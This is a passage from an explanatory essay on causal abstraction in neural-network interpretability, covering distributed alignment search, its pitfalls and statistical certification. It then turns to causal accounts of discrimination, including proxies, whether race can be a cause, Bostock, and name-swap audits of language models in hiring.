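| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Base with h₁ from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Base with y₁ from the source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The swap fails because the first input affects both neurons, and we copied only one of them. The last row uses different variables, which are mixtures of the neurons:

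- y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂
- y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

We have rotated the axes by 20°. If we substitute the formulas for the neurons, y₁ equals the first input and y₂ the second. To swap y₁, we calculate y₁ and y₂ for the base, replace y₁ with its value from the source, and convert back to h₁ and h₂. With this alignment, every swap agrees with the small model.

This changes the variables in the same way as replacing a family's food spending with its total spending. Holding h₂ fixed is a different experiment from holding y₂ fixed.

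The wrong alignment is also hard to catch. Swapping h₁ gives the wrong output for only one of the 16 combinations of base and source, the one in the table, so the accuracy is 94%. A network that answered "false" every time would score 75%. A high score is therefore weak evidence for an alignment unless we know what a bad alignment would have scored.

### Learning the rotation

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues proposed a method for learning it, called distributed alignment search. We decide how many dimensions each PW-variable gets, freeze the network, and adjust the rotation step by step until the swaps produce the outputs that the small model predicts.

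Their main test in 2023 used a network that received four objects and judged whether the first pair and the second pair were either both matched or both mismatched. The answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but "false" for (A, B, C, C). One small causal model checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. With a learned rotation, the network's first layer matched this model with an accuracy of 1.00, where chance is about 0.50. Among alignments that used whole neurons, the best one found by direct search scored 0.60, and the one closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. A different small causal model, which stores only the first object until the final step, never scored much above 0.50.

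In a second test, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence implies another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" instead of "taxi". A small causal model with a variable for whether the first word implies the second matched perfectly. But the researchers could split the matching directions into one part that identified the first word and another that identified the second, with an accuracy of up to 0.98. So BERT seems to have stored the two words at that point, but not yet the relation between them. The same kind of split failed in the network that compared pairs, which suggests that it had stored whether the objects matched.

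A PW-variable can therefore get a perfect score even if the network has not yet computed it, because the activations we copy may contain all the information needed to compute it.

### How Llama counts months

Researchers now use the method on much larger networks. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" When the question added at most one full cycle (12 months, 7 days or 24 hours), the model correctly answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of questions about times on a 24-hour clock.

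One way to find the answer is to move six places around a circle of twelve months. Another is to add 6 and 8 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. The circle seemed a natural guess because earlier researchers had found that language models represent months in a circle. But both methods give the same answers and differ only in their intermediate variables, so we can't tell from Llama's answers alone which one it uses.

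The researchers first looked for where the calculation happens. Just before a block of neurons in layer 18, swapping the starting month between two questions produced the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after that block, this success rate fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the directions for the answer now worked in nearly every case. The network had apparently combined the two numbers in that block.

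They then made swaps between different tasks. If Llama computes an ordinary sum to answer questions about months, copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into any of those questions should produce "February". Such swaps gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, the rate was about the same as Llama's accuracy on comparable questions without intervention. In the other direction, copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem should produce 14. The output was never a month, and it matched the prediction in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114.

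The second kind of swap distinguishes between sums that lead to the same month. Both 3 and 15 lead to March, but copying them into an addition problem gave different numbers. Llama gets some questions about months wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. When the researchers copied from these questions, the correct sum appeared in 63% of the interventions, so Llama's mistake often seems to be in converting the sum to a month.

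The small model "add, then convert" is only approximately right. It doesn't predict answers like 114. The researchers tentatively suggest that Llama gives such answers because counting months doesn't require keeping track of hundreds. The model also doesn't rule out other processes in the cases where the swaps failed. Still, it passed tests that the circle model would have failed.

The same study found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that block, that do the adding for all the tasks. They form clusters that track the sum in cycles of different lengths, such as 2, 5 and 10. Individual neurons can therefore be worth studying, though making sense of these ones required a prior analysis of directions.

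### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if we allow every reversible map, then under fairly weak assumptions any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it.

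We can see how the proof works by matching the "and" network to an algorithm it doesn't use. This algorithm first computes D, which is 1 if the two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. It then answers "true" if the first input is 1 and D is 0. The algorithm gives the right answer for all four inputs, but the network's neurons hold only weighted sums, and no neuron or mixture of neurons tracks D.

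1. Give the network's state for each input a code made of two labels, both of which name the input. The state for (1, 0) gets the code "10, 10".
2. Let the first label stand for D. This is possible because we can work out D from the name of the input. The second label keeps track of everything else.
3. Swap D from the source (1, 1) into the base (1, 0). The code becomes "11, 10", which no input produces.
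4. The algorithm now has a first input of 1 and a D of 0, so its answer is "true". We therefore decide that "11, 10" is the code for some state where the network answers "true", such as h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 2.
5. Do the same for the other 11 mixed codes. Altogether, three need a state where the network answers "true" and nine need one where it answers "false". There are infinitely many of each to choose from.

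Every swap now agrees with the algorithm, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. But we got this result by working out the right answers ourselves and writing them into the map.

The general proof does this layer by layer. It assumes that we could number all possible inputs, as we can with texts and digital images, and that two different inputs never produce the same activations. It also assumes that every layer has states leading to each possible output, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables. Because activations can vary continuously, there are always enough unused states for the mixed codes.

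The proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some, using small reversible neural networks as the maps. They tested four Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. Only the two largest models had learned the task. Yet the flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to all four models even before the models were trained, when their weights were random. In this respect the experiment went further than the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task.

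When we match causal variables to a network's inputs, Baron lets us group the inputs however we like, but the values of each group are simply the combinations of its entries. In distributed alignment search, we fix the size of each group beforehand but can choose freely how the network's states map to the causal variables. Free grouping made it too easy to call an input part of a cause, and requiring causes to be minimal solved that problem. A free choice of map can lead to a worse mistake, attributing to the network an algorithm it doesn't have, and this has no equally simple remedy.

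### Restricting the map

One response is to go back to rotations or other linear maps, which rules out the false match in our example. With a linear map, the effect of a swap on the network's total depends on how the source differs from the base, and the effects of separate differences add up. The base (1, 0) has a total of −0.52. Swapping in D from either (0, 0) or (1, 1) should change the answer to "true", so each swap must add more than 0.52. The source (0, 1) differs from the base in both of these ways, so swapping in its D would add more than 1.04 and also give "true". But D is 1 for (0, 1), so the algorithm's answer is "false", and no linear map can give the correct answer for all three swaps.

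Sutter and colleagues also tested networks they had trained to use a known algorithm. The task was to judge whether "(a and b) or (b and c)" is true. One algorithm works out "a and b" and "b and c" separately, while the other works out "a or c" first and then combines it with b. In the relevant layer of networks trained to use the first algorithm, linear maps matched that algorithm almost perfectly, while the second scored about 0.75. In networks trained to use the second algorithm, that algorithm scored almost perfectly and the first scored about 0.65. With flexible maps, the two algorithms scored nearly the same in both cases.

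A network may store information in a non-linear way, and a linear map could then miss a variable that the network uses. The more flexible we make the map to avoid this, the less we learn from a match. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to choose how flexible the map should be.

Linear maps can also produce misleading matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but can't affect the output, because it isn't connected to anything later in the network. We then try to match the model to an absurd rule in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

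Suppose the extra neuron is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and the value along a direction for grammatical number is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. We rotate the axes by 45°, so that one new axis runs halfway between gender and number, and swap only the position along that axis.

| | Gender neuron | Number direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −3 | −1 | is |
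| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 3 | −1 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 2 | are |

The two numbers sum to −4 for the base and 2 for the source, so the swap has to raise the sum by 6. Because of the angle, it adds 3 to each number. This moves the value along the grammatical number direction from singular to plural, so it looks as if changing the subject from a man to a woman changed the verb.

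We read the gender from the source sentence and then moved the number direction to fit. Changing the gender neuron alone doesn't change the verb, so the neuron isn't a direct cause of it. This suggests testing the parts of a matched direction separately, as a precaution. That is harder in a real model, because nobody has labelled the parts. Distributed alignment search with linear maps has reportedly found such "parasite features" in trained models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

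### Testing the map on something new

A second response is to keep the map but test it on unfamiliar inputs, where a map that works by memorising the right answers should fail. The flexible maps for the untrained Pythia models had worked on new sentences, but those sentences used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested a 410-million-parameter model with names that weren't in the training sentences, the flexible map failed on the untrained version. It still worked perfectly on the trained version, and a linear map did reasonably well there too.

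The new cases therefore have to differ from the old ones in a way that memorising wouldn't cover, and holding back some of the data doesn't guarantee this. The swaps between months and addition are a good example. The researchers had learned the directions for each task separately, so the directions had not been trained to make a question about August produce the number 14.

But a false match, such as a parasite feature, could still pass such a test, since a direction that separates men from women may also do so for new names.

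### States that the network never reaches

Step 4 of the false match relied on states that no input produces. This is a general concern about changing activations because, as with impossible inputs, training hardly constrains what a network does with states it doesn't reach.

Unreached states can hide a real match or make a false one look real. In the "and" network, swapping h₁ gave h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 0.94, which no input produces, and it wrongly appeared that nothing in the network corresponded to V₁. Swapping y₁ instead gave exactly the state for (1, 1). In the false match with D, unreached states made a wrong algorithm look right.

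According to *Parasite Features*, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a swap can work by activating a "dormant" direction, one that is always zero on real data but affects the output when pushed away from zero. Others replied that using such directions in an intervention isn't inherently wrong. Whether it is a problem seems to depend on what claim the intervention is meant to support. The change in output is a real response of the network, which might matter to an engineer who plans to steer it, but it isn't evidence that the network uses the direction to answer ordinary questions.

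Some of the evidence about Llama is weaker for this reason. Besides swapping activations, the researchers steered the model by rewriting the cycles that represent the sum. They had to make these cycles ten times as strong as normal before the answers changed as predicted. They acknowledge that the cycles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. The swaps are better evidence of what Llama ordinarily does because they used activations at their natural strength.

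### Which changes count as setting the variable?

Whenever a swap gives the wrong output, the small model may be wrong, or the swap may not have set the variable we meant to set. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows how easily we can use the second explanation to avoid ever rejecting a model.

In their example, Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries other actions until B is 5 and A has its usual distribution, and Sofia says she was right. But her only reason for accepting this last action as an intervention on B alone was that the result matched her prediction. Someone who thought that B causes A could confirm their own prediction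 in the same way.

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under Sofia's rule, every causal model that fits the ordinary data also passes every experiment. They also prove that four reasonable-sounding requirements leave us with no other rule, at least for actions that change anything we measure:

- If an action has the results that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
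- An action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions we are considering.
- An action that creates dependencies between variables that the model rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

To make a model testable, we have to give up at least one of these. For instance, we could accept only interventions that make a variable completely independent of its usual causes. Some results would then have no acceptable explanation and would refute the model. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a model of total cholesterol and heart disease can be refuted in this way.

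Inside a network, the alignment map determines which changes to the activations count as setting a PW-variable. If we adjust the map until the network's outputs agree with the small model, and then cite that agreement as evidence, we are reasoning in a circle, as Sofia did. We avoid this by fixing the map first and then making predictions that could turn out false. Tests on new names and on swaps between tasks are therefore better evidence than a higher score on the original swaps.

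### How certain can we be of a match?

Even with a fixed map, nobody can try every swap. Asiaee treats the interchange intervention accuracy as an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions, which we estimate from a sample. If we run n randomly chosen swaps, then with 95% confidence the true accuracy is within this distance of the one we observe:

√(ln 40 / 2n)

For 1,000 swaps the margin is 0.043, so an observed accuracy of 0.97 could mean a true accuracy of about 0.93. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes more than 18,000 swaps. The formula also assumes that we chose n in advance. Researchers often look at results as they come in and stop when they are satisfied, which makes lucky streaks more likely to be published. A simple version of Asiaee's correction for this widens the margin at 1,000 swaps to 0.095. In the paper's experiments, a version that adapts to how much the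 results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests to certify a claim.

The choice of population matters as much as the number of swaps. Suppose a model has ten variables and each swap replaces each of them with probability 0.1. A swap then changes one variable on average. If the probability is 0.5, the average rises to five, which is a much harder test, and the same alignment may get a different score. A reported accuracy is therefore incomplete without a description of how the swaps were sampled.

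An average can also hide a rare failure. The wrong alignment for the "and" network failed on one combination in 16, and 20 random swaps would miss that combination more than a quarter of the time. Instead of choosing interventions at random, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, start with a set of candidate models that all fit the ordinary data and find an intervention for which their predictions differ. They run it on the network, discard the candidates that predicted the wrong result, and repeat until the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every permitted intervention. If the true model was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate is guaranteed to predict the network's response to all the permitted interventions, including those that nobody ran.

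The researchers tried this on networks that read images of three coloured digits, in which ink colour was correlated with digit size. After 60,000 training examples, ordinary networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers differed from the correct, shape-based ones 26% of the time. Answers based on colour would have differed from them just as often. Certifying what a network was responding to took an average of 13.6 edits per image.

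The guarantee depends on the true model being among the candidates, which is hard to check. If every candidate assumes that information passes through a certain unit, but the network has a route around it, certificates about interventions on that unit can be worthless without any sign of a problem. Running 20 further random interventions as a check exposed 69% of these worthless certificates and missed the rest.

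## Can an attribute cause a decision if the model never receives it?

An applicant who suspects that race affected a loan decision wants to know what would have happened if their race, and nothing else, had been different. Race, sex and religion are protected attributes, which means the law forbids certain decisions from depending on them. If a bank's model has an input for race, anyone with access can change that input and rerun the model. If the bank has removed the input, this test is impossible, but race may still affect the output through other facts about the applicant.

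### When race is an input

Baron describes an applicant called Alex, whose bank feeds race into its model and refuses him a loan. Suppose, for illustration, that the model requires an income of 70,000 from people of Alex's race and 60,000 from everyone else, and Alex earns 55,000. A list of smallest changes might correctly include earning 15,000 more but omit that 5,000 more would have been enough if he had been of another race. Many methods list only changes that a person could realistically make, so, as Baron points out, they are almost guaranteed to omit race even when it is a cause.

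Changing Alex's race entry alone doesn't get him the loan, because an income of 55,000 is too low for applicants of any race. Race and income together are still a cause in Baron's sense but, as with Mr Jones's MBA, race is not part of any minimal cause unless we limit the increase in income to less than 15,000. For someone of Alex's race who earns 65,000, changing the race entry alone turns the refusal into an approval. An auditor who tested only Alex's application could therefore miss a rule that denies other people loans because of their race.

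### When the attribute is not an input

Suppose the bank now deletes the race input. Every PW-variable in Baron's procedure stands for one or more inputs, so no intervention within that variable set can show that race is a cause. To test whether it is, we need a wider set of variables that includes facts about the applicants themselves.

The easiest case is an attribute that people can change, such as religion. Suppose there are two religious groups of equal size, A and B, and a model whose only input is the applicant's postcode. The model approves everyone from one postcode and refuses everyone else. That postcode is home to 80% of group A and 20% of group B, so those are also the two groups' approval rates.

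There are at least two ways this could have come about:

- Religion affects where people live. Group A's place of worship is in the approved postcode, and members move there to be near it.
- Where people grew up affects both their religion and their address. Half of the applicants grew up in the north of the city, where 90% of people belong to group A, and half in the south, where 10% do. Of those from the north, 87.5% now live in the approved postcode, compared with 12.5% of those from the south, whatever their religion.

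The second story gives the same approval rates as the first. For group A, the rate is 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8. But setting people's religion would have different results in the two stories.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in the bank's records, both stories | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Rate if we set religion, and religion affects address | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
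| Rate if we set religion, and upbringing explains both | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

We can't find out which story is true by rerunning the model, because in both stories the postcode entry is the only input and the only direct cause of the output. In the first story, religion is an indirect cause of the output. Records of religion and postcode alone wouldn't be enough either. Adding records of where people grew up would help, because in the second story, members of both groups who grew up in the same place are equally likely to live in the approved postcode.

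An effect of zero doesn't make the lending rule acceptable. Group B still gets far fewer loans, and someone could object to that without claiming that religion causes the refusals.

### Which routes count as discrimination?

Even an effect of 60 points may not be discrimination, depending on how it comes about. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) discusses admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. After adjusting for department, women had a slightly higher rate than men. If we accept choice of department as a fair reason for the difference, it is what the paper calls a resolving variable.

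Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish two attitudes to such cases. A sceptic objects to every causal route from the attribute to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable. Someone with a more benevolent view accepts every route unless it passes through a proxy, which is an effect of the attribute that should not influence the decision, such as a name or the language spoken at home. In the first story about postcodes, a sceptic would object unless the bank could justify using the postcode. Someone with the benevolent view would object only if they considered the postcode a proxy.

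The paper also proves that correlations among the attribute, the other features, the real outcome and the prediction can't always answer the sceptic's question, because two different causal graphs can produce the same data.

People also use the word "proxy" in different ways. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys the definitions and finds that almost everyone condemns proxy discrimination while disagreeing about what it is. Kilbertus and colleagues define it by an intervention. A model's output R shows no proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if, for any two values p and p′:

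P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

Interventions on a proxy are often easier to describe than interventions on race or sex. But this definition has a surprising consequence. Suppose living in a certain district lowers people's credit scores by 40 points because few lenders operate there, and we consider the district a proxy for race. A model could use the credit score alone or add 40 points for people from the district.

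| | Effect of changing only the district entry | Effect of really living in the district |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score only | 0 | −40 |
| Credit score, plus 40 for the district | +40 | 0 |

The first model doesn't receive the district, yet it shows proxy discrimination. The second model avoids this by using the district to cancel its effect on credit scores. An auditor who changed only the models' inputs would reach the opposite conclusion, flagging the district as a cause in the second model but not in the first.

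The general calculation is short. Let the credit score be X = cA + dP + N, where A is the attribute and N is everything else, and let the model's output be R = aP + bX. Setting P to p gives:

R = (a + bd)p + b(cA + N)

The proxy has no effect if a = −bd. In the example, b = 1 and d = −40, so a = 40. The term bcA remains, so race may still affect the output by other routes. Someone with the benevolent view accepts this remaining effect, but a sceptic may not.

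### Can anyone intervene on race or sex?

People can convert to another religion, so we have some idea of what setting that variable would involve, but race and sex are harder. The statistician Paul Holland divided possible causes into treatments and attributes. A drug is a treatment because we could either give it to a patient or withhold it from the same patient. Race is an attribute, and Holland argued that a person whose race changed would no longer be the same person. He concluded that attributes can be associated with outcomes but can't cause them. In *Causation and Race* (2003), Holland still gives race a role in causal research, because it can help show how the effect of something else, such as a training programme, varies between people.

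*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) illustrates the objection with a 1984 television sketch. In the sketch, the Black comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how people in New York treat a white man. The make-up changes how he looks, but it is hard to say what a white Eddie Murphy would have been like, because living as a Black man in the United States had shaped his education, humour and way of speaking.

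Dong thinks Holland's rule excludes too much, since scientists routinely study the effects of attributes such as mass and chemical composition. But because people disagree about what race is, Dong advises against using it as a cause by default. If race is biological, it is unclear which genes an intervention should change, since there is probably no set of genetic variants that identifies each race. If belonging to a race includes having a certain upbringing, the intervention must change that too. If race depends on ancestry by definition, changing a person's race means changing the race of their ancestors.

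The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi has given two arguments that race can be a cause. First, he suggests that we could in principle assign race to embryos by altering their genes and choosing their mothers. Dong replies that the treatments would then be genetic engineering and upbringing, not race. Second, Marcellesi imagines a society with two racial groups that are identical in education, work experience and every other possible cause of wages. If one group still gets fewer well-paid jobs, he argues, race must be the reason. Dong answers that racial groups in real societies differ in many ways, which is why race is so hard to define. A conclusion about the imaginary society therefore may not apply to real ones.

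Dong lists Clark and Madelyn Glymour, who wrote the 2014 commentary "Race and Sex Are Causes", among the researchers who want a more liberal rule about which variables can be causes. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) presents an argument for their side from the philosopher Naftali Weinberger. He argues that researchers can't make people smoke, yet they can estimate the effects of smoking by comparing smokers with similar non-smokers, even if a particular smoker would have been a very different person without cigarettes.

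This is a good reply to the complaint that nobody can change a person's race in practice. But it doesn't settle in what respects the people we compare have to be similar, which is the difficult part for race and sex.

### What should stay the same?

The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which concerned a man whose employer had fired him for being gay. Federal law forbids firing people because of their sex. The court's test was to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". But there are two ways to change the employee's sex, depending on how we describe whom he was attracted to.

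| | Attracted to | Same-sex attraction | Fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee, a man | men | yes | yes |
| A woman, holding "attracted to men" fixed | men | no | no |
| A woman, holding "same-sex attraction" fixed | women | yes | yes |

The majority compared the first row with the second and concluded that sex had made the difference, while the dissenting judges compared the first row with the third. As with the family's rent and food budget, each choice of what to hold fixed defines a different experiment. We can't tell from the word "sex" which experiment to run, so the judges needed a view about what the law is meant to prevent.

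Kohler-Hausmann argues that this problem undermines the approach of measuring discrimination as the effect of race. She agrees that practical limits on changing someone's race don't matter much, but objects that we can change race by itself only if we reduce it to its signs, such as skin colour or a name. She holds that slavery, segregation, and unequal access to jobs and housing created racial categories and gave those signs their meaning. If so, holding everything else fixed removes part of what race is.

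One of Kohler-Hausmann's examples is a series of police stings in which undercover agents recruited people to rob drug dealers' houses that didn't exist. In 18 such cases in New York, none of the 95 defendants was white. A judge still refused to order the government to hand over its records, partly because the defendants, in a case where Kohler-Hausmann had submitted an expert report, couldn't point to similar white people whom the agents had passed over. The government can usually find some difference between the people it targets and everyone else, such as a criminal record or living in a high-crime area. Whether to hold those differences fixed depends on how they arose and on whether it is fair to choose targets that way. She thinks we need a moral theory to decide this, and that no measurement of a causal effect can replace it.

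Mossé and his co-authors accept much of this but think that causal models can accommodate it. If names, schools and neighbourhoods partly make up race, they can't be in the same variable set as race, because the variables in a set must be independently fixable. They therefore put race in one model and its constituents in another, and connect the two with an alignment map, as researchers do when they match a small causal model to a network's activations. To intervene on race, we change some of the constituents until the map gives a different race.

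Such an intervention can be ambiguous in the same way as setting total cholesterol. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a CV and replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, both change the race that a reader would probably infer, but they may affect the decision differently. If all such changes have about the same effect, we can call it the effect of race. Whether they do is largely an empirical question, according to Mossé and colleagues, but they think that deciding which facts belong in the map is partly a moral one.

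Their proposal shows where the disagreement with Kohler-Hausmann lies but doesn't settle it. An auditor can say which constituents they changed, and a critic who thinks the auditor should have changed others can ask for another test.

### Changing the perception of an attribute

Another response is to intervene on what the decision-maker perceives. The statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin treat the employer or police officer as the subject of the experiment, and the perceived race of the applicant or suspect as the treatment. This treatment occurs at a definite moment, and researchers can vary it without changing anyone's life history. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view in research on causal inference. They point out that it matters a great deal whether the view is right, because such studies can support or discredit discrimination claims in court.

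The perception of race may be as hard to isolate as race itself. Mossé and colleagues mention evidence that a name can change how people interpret the rest of an application, including the applicant's university and home town. This isn't a serious problem for someone who wants to know what caused a decision, because the new interpretation is part of how the name affects it, as with the prices in the grocery prompts.

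The proposal also has no clear meaning for a model that doesn't infer anyone's race. The postcode model has one input and no separate step for inferring the applicant's group, so there is no perception to change apart from the postcode. A language model is more like a human reader, since it can infer identity from other details. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which nine models inferred applicants' demographic identity from CVs stripped of identifying details. Deleting the name may therefore not stop such a model from responding to race.

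### Swapping names

For decades, researchers have sent employers identical applications under different names, and they now run the same experiment on language models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used about 6,000 real job postings and made four pairs of candidate profiles for each. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name distinctive of Black Americans and the other a name distinctive of white Americans. Fourteen models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

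GPT-3.5, from 2023, preferred the white-sounding names. Of its 24,024 pairs, it accepted only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 and only the one with the Black-sounding name in 443:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%

The 13 newer models either showed no clear gap or preferred Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 percentage points.

The gap is an average, so it can be small even when many individual answers change. Every newer model, including those with no clear gap, gave the two candidates different answers in at least 547 pairs, or 2.3% of the total. In those pairs, the name changed the answer. This doesn't show that race changed it, because swapping one white-sounding name for another might also have changed some answers. An auditor could find out how many by making such swaps as a control.

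Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five more recent models on job applications, loan applications and emergency medical cases. They took 12 profiles of each type, gave each profile 40 different names, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking, making 40,726 requests in total. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no statistically significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons, which compared white-sounding names with Black, Hispanic or Asian ones, or men's names with women's. In hiring, profiles with Black-sounding names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference below the threshold.

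The models always ranked four candidates equal when they differed only in the race that their names suggested. This is weak evidence of fairness, because the models also ranked candidates equal when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked an open question about the purpose of such a comparison, the models usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the profiles also differed in quality, with each race appearing equally often at every quality level. They detected no effect of the names in these rankings, but hiring was the only case in which they could rule out a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study. Being listed first helped a candidate about twice as much as the largest effect of race or gender, though the difference could be due to chance.

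### What does a name stand for?

In both audits, the variable the researchers changed was a name. A name can suggest race, but also social class, age (because first names go in and out of fashion) or religion. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design can't separate race from class. Gao and colleagues gave both candidates in a pair the same age, which makes age a less likely explanation for the gaps they found, but class remains a possible one. Using many names prevents any single name's associations from deciding the result, but it doesn't help with associations that most of the names in a group share.

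To separate race from class, an auditor could choose names within one racial group that suggest different social classes. If swapping these names changed decisions as much as swapping names between racial groups, class would be a plausible explanation.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, show how much an estimate can depend on exactly what changes. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept education, skills and work history the same. The women's and men's versions differed in name, title and pronouns, but also in wording, so a man might be "decisive" where a woman was "empathetic". Five language models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations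 of model and role, by 1% to 2.8%.

The researchers then varied the two kinds of cue separately on 300 of the CVs, using four of the models. The masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for about a third to three fifths of the gap. So "the effect of gender" was partly an effect of describing men and women differently. The combined figure is closer to a natural effect, since people often describe men and women differently. But an applicant who wants to know whether putting "Ms" instead of "Mr" lowered her estimate needs the figure for name, title and pronouns alone.

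Keita and colleagues also checked what race the models inferred. Four models identified the intended race at least 98.5% of the time for the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 8% of the time for the white versions, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. For these models, swapping a white version for a Black one may change the inferred race from "unknown" to "Black" rather than from "white" to "Black".

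A more basic limitation of name swaps is that they can't reveal a proxy elsewhere in the application, because they keep everything except the name the same, including any address. A model that approved everyone from one postcode and nobody else would make the same decision for both applications in every pair. It would pass the audit with a gap of zero even if it approved 80% of one group and 20% of the other. To discover this, an auditor has to change the postcode, then find out who lives where and why.
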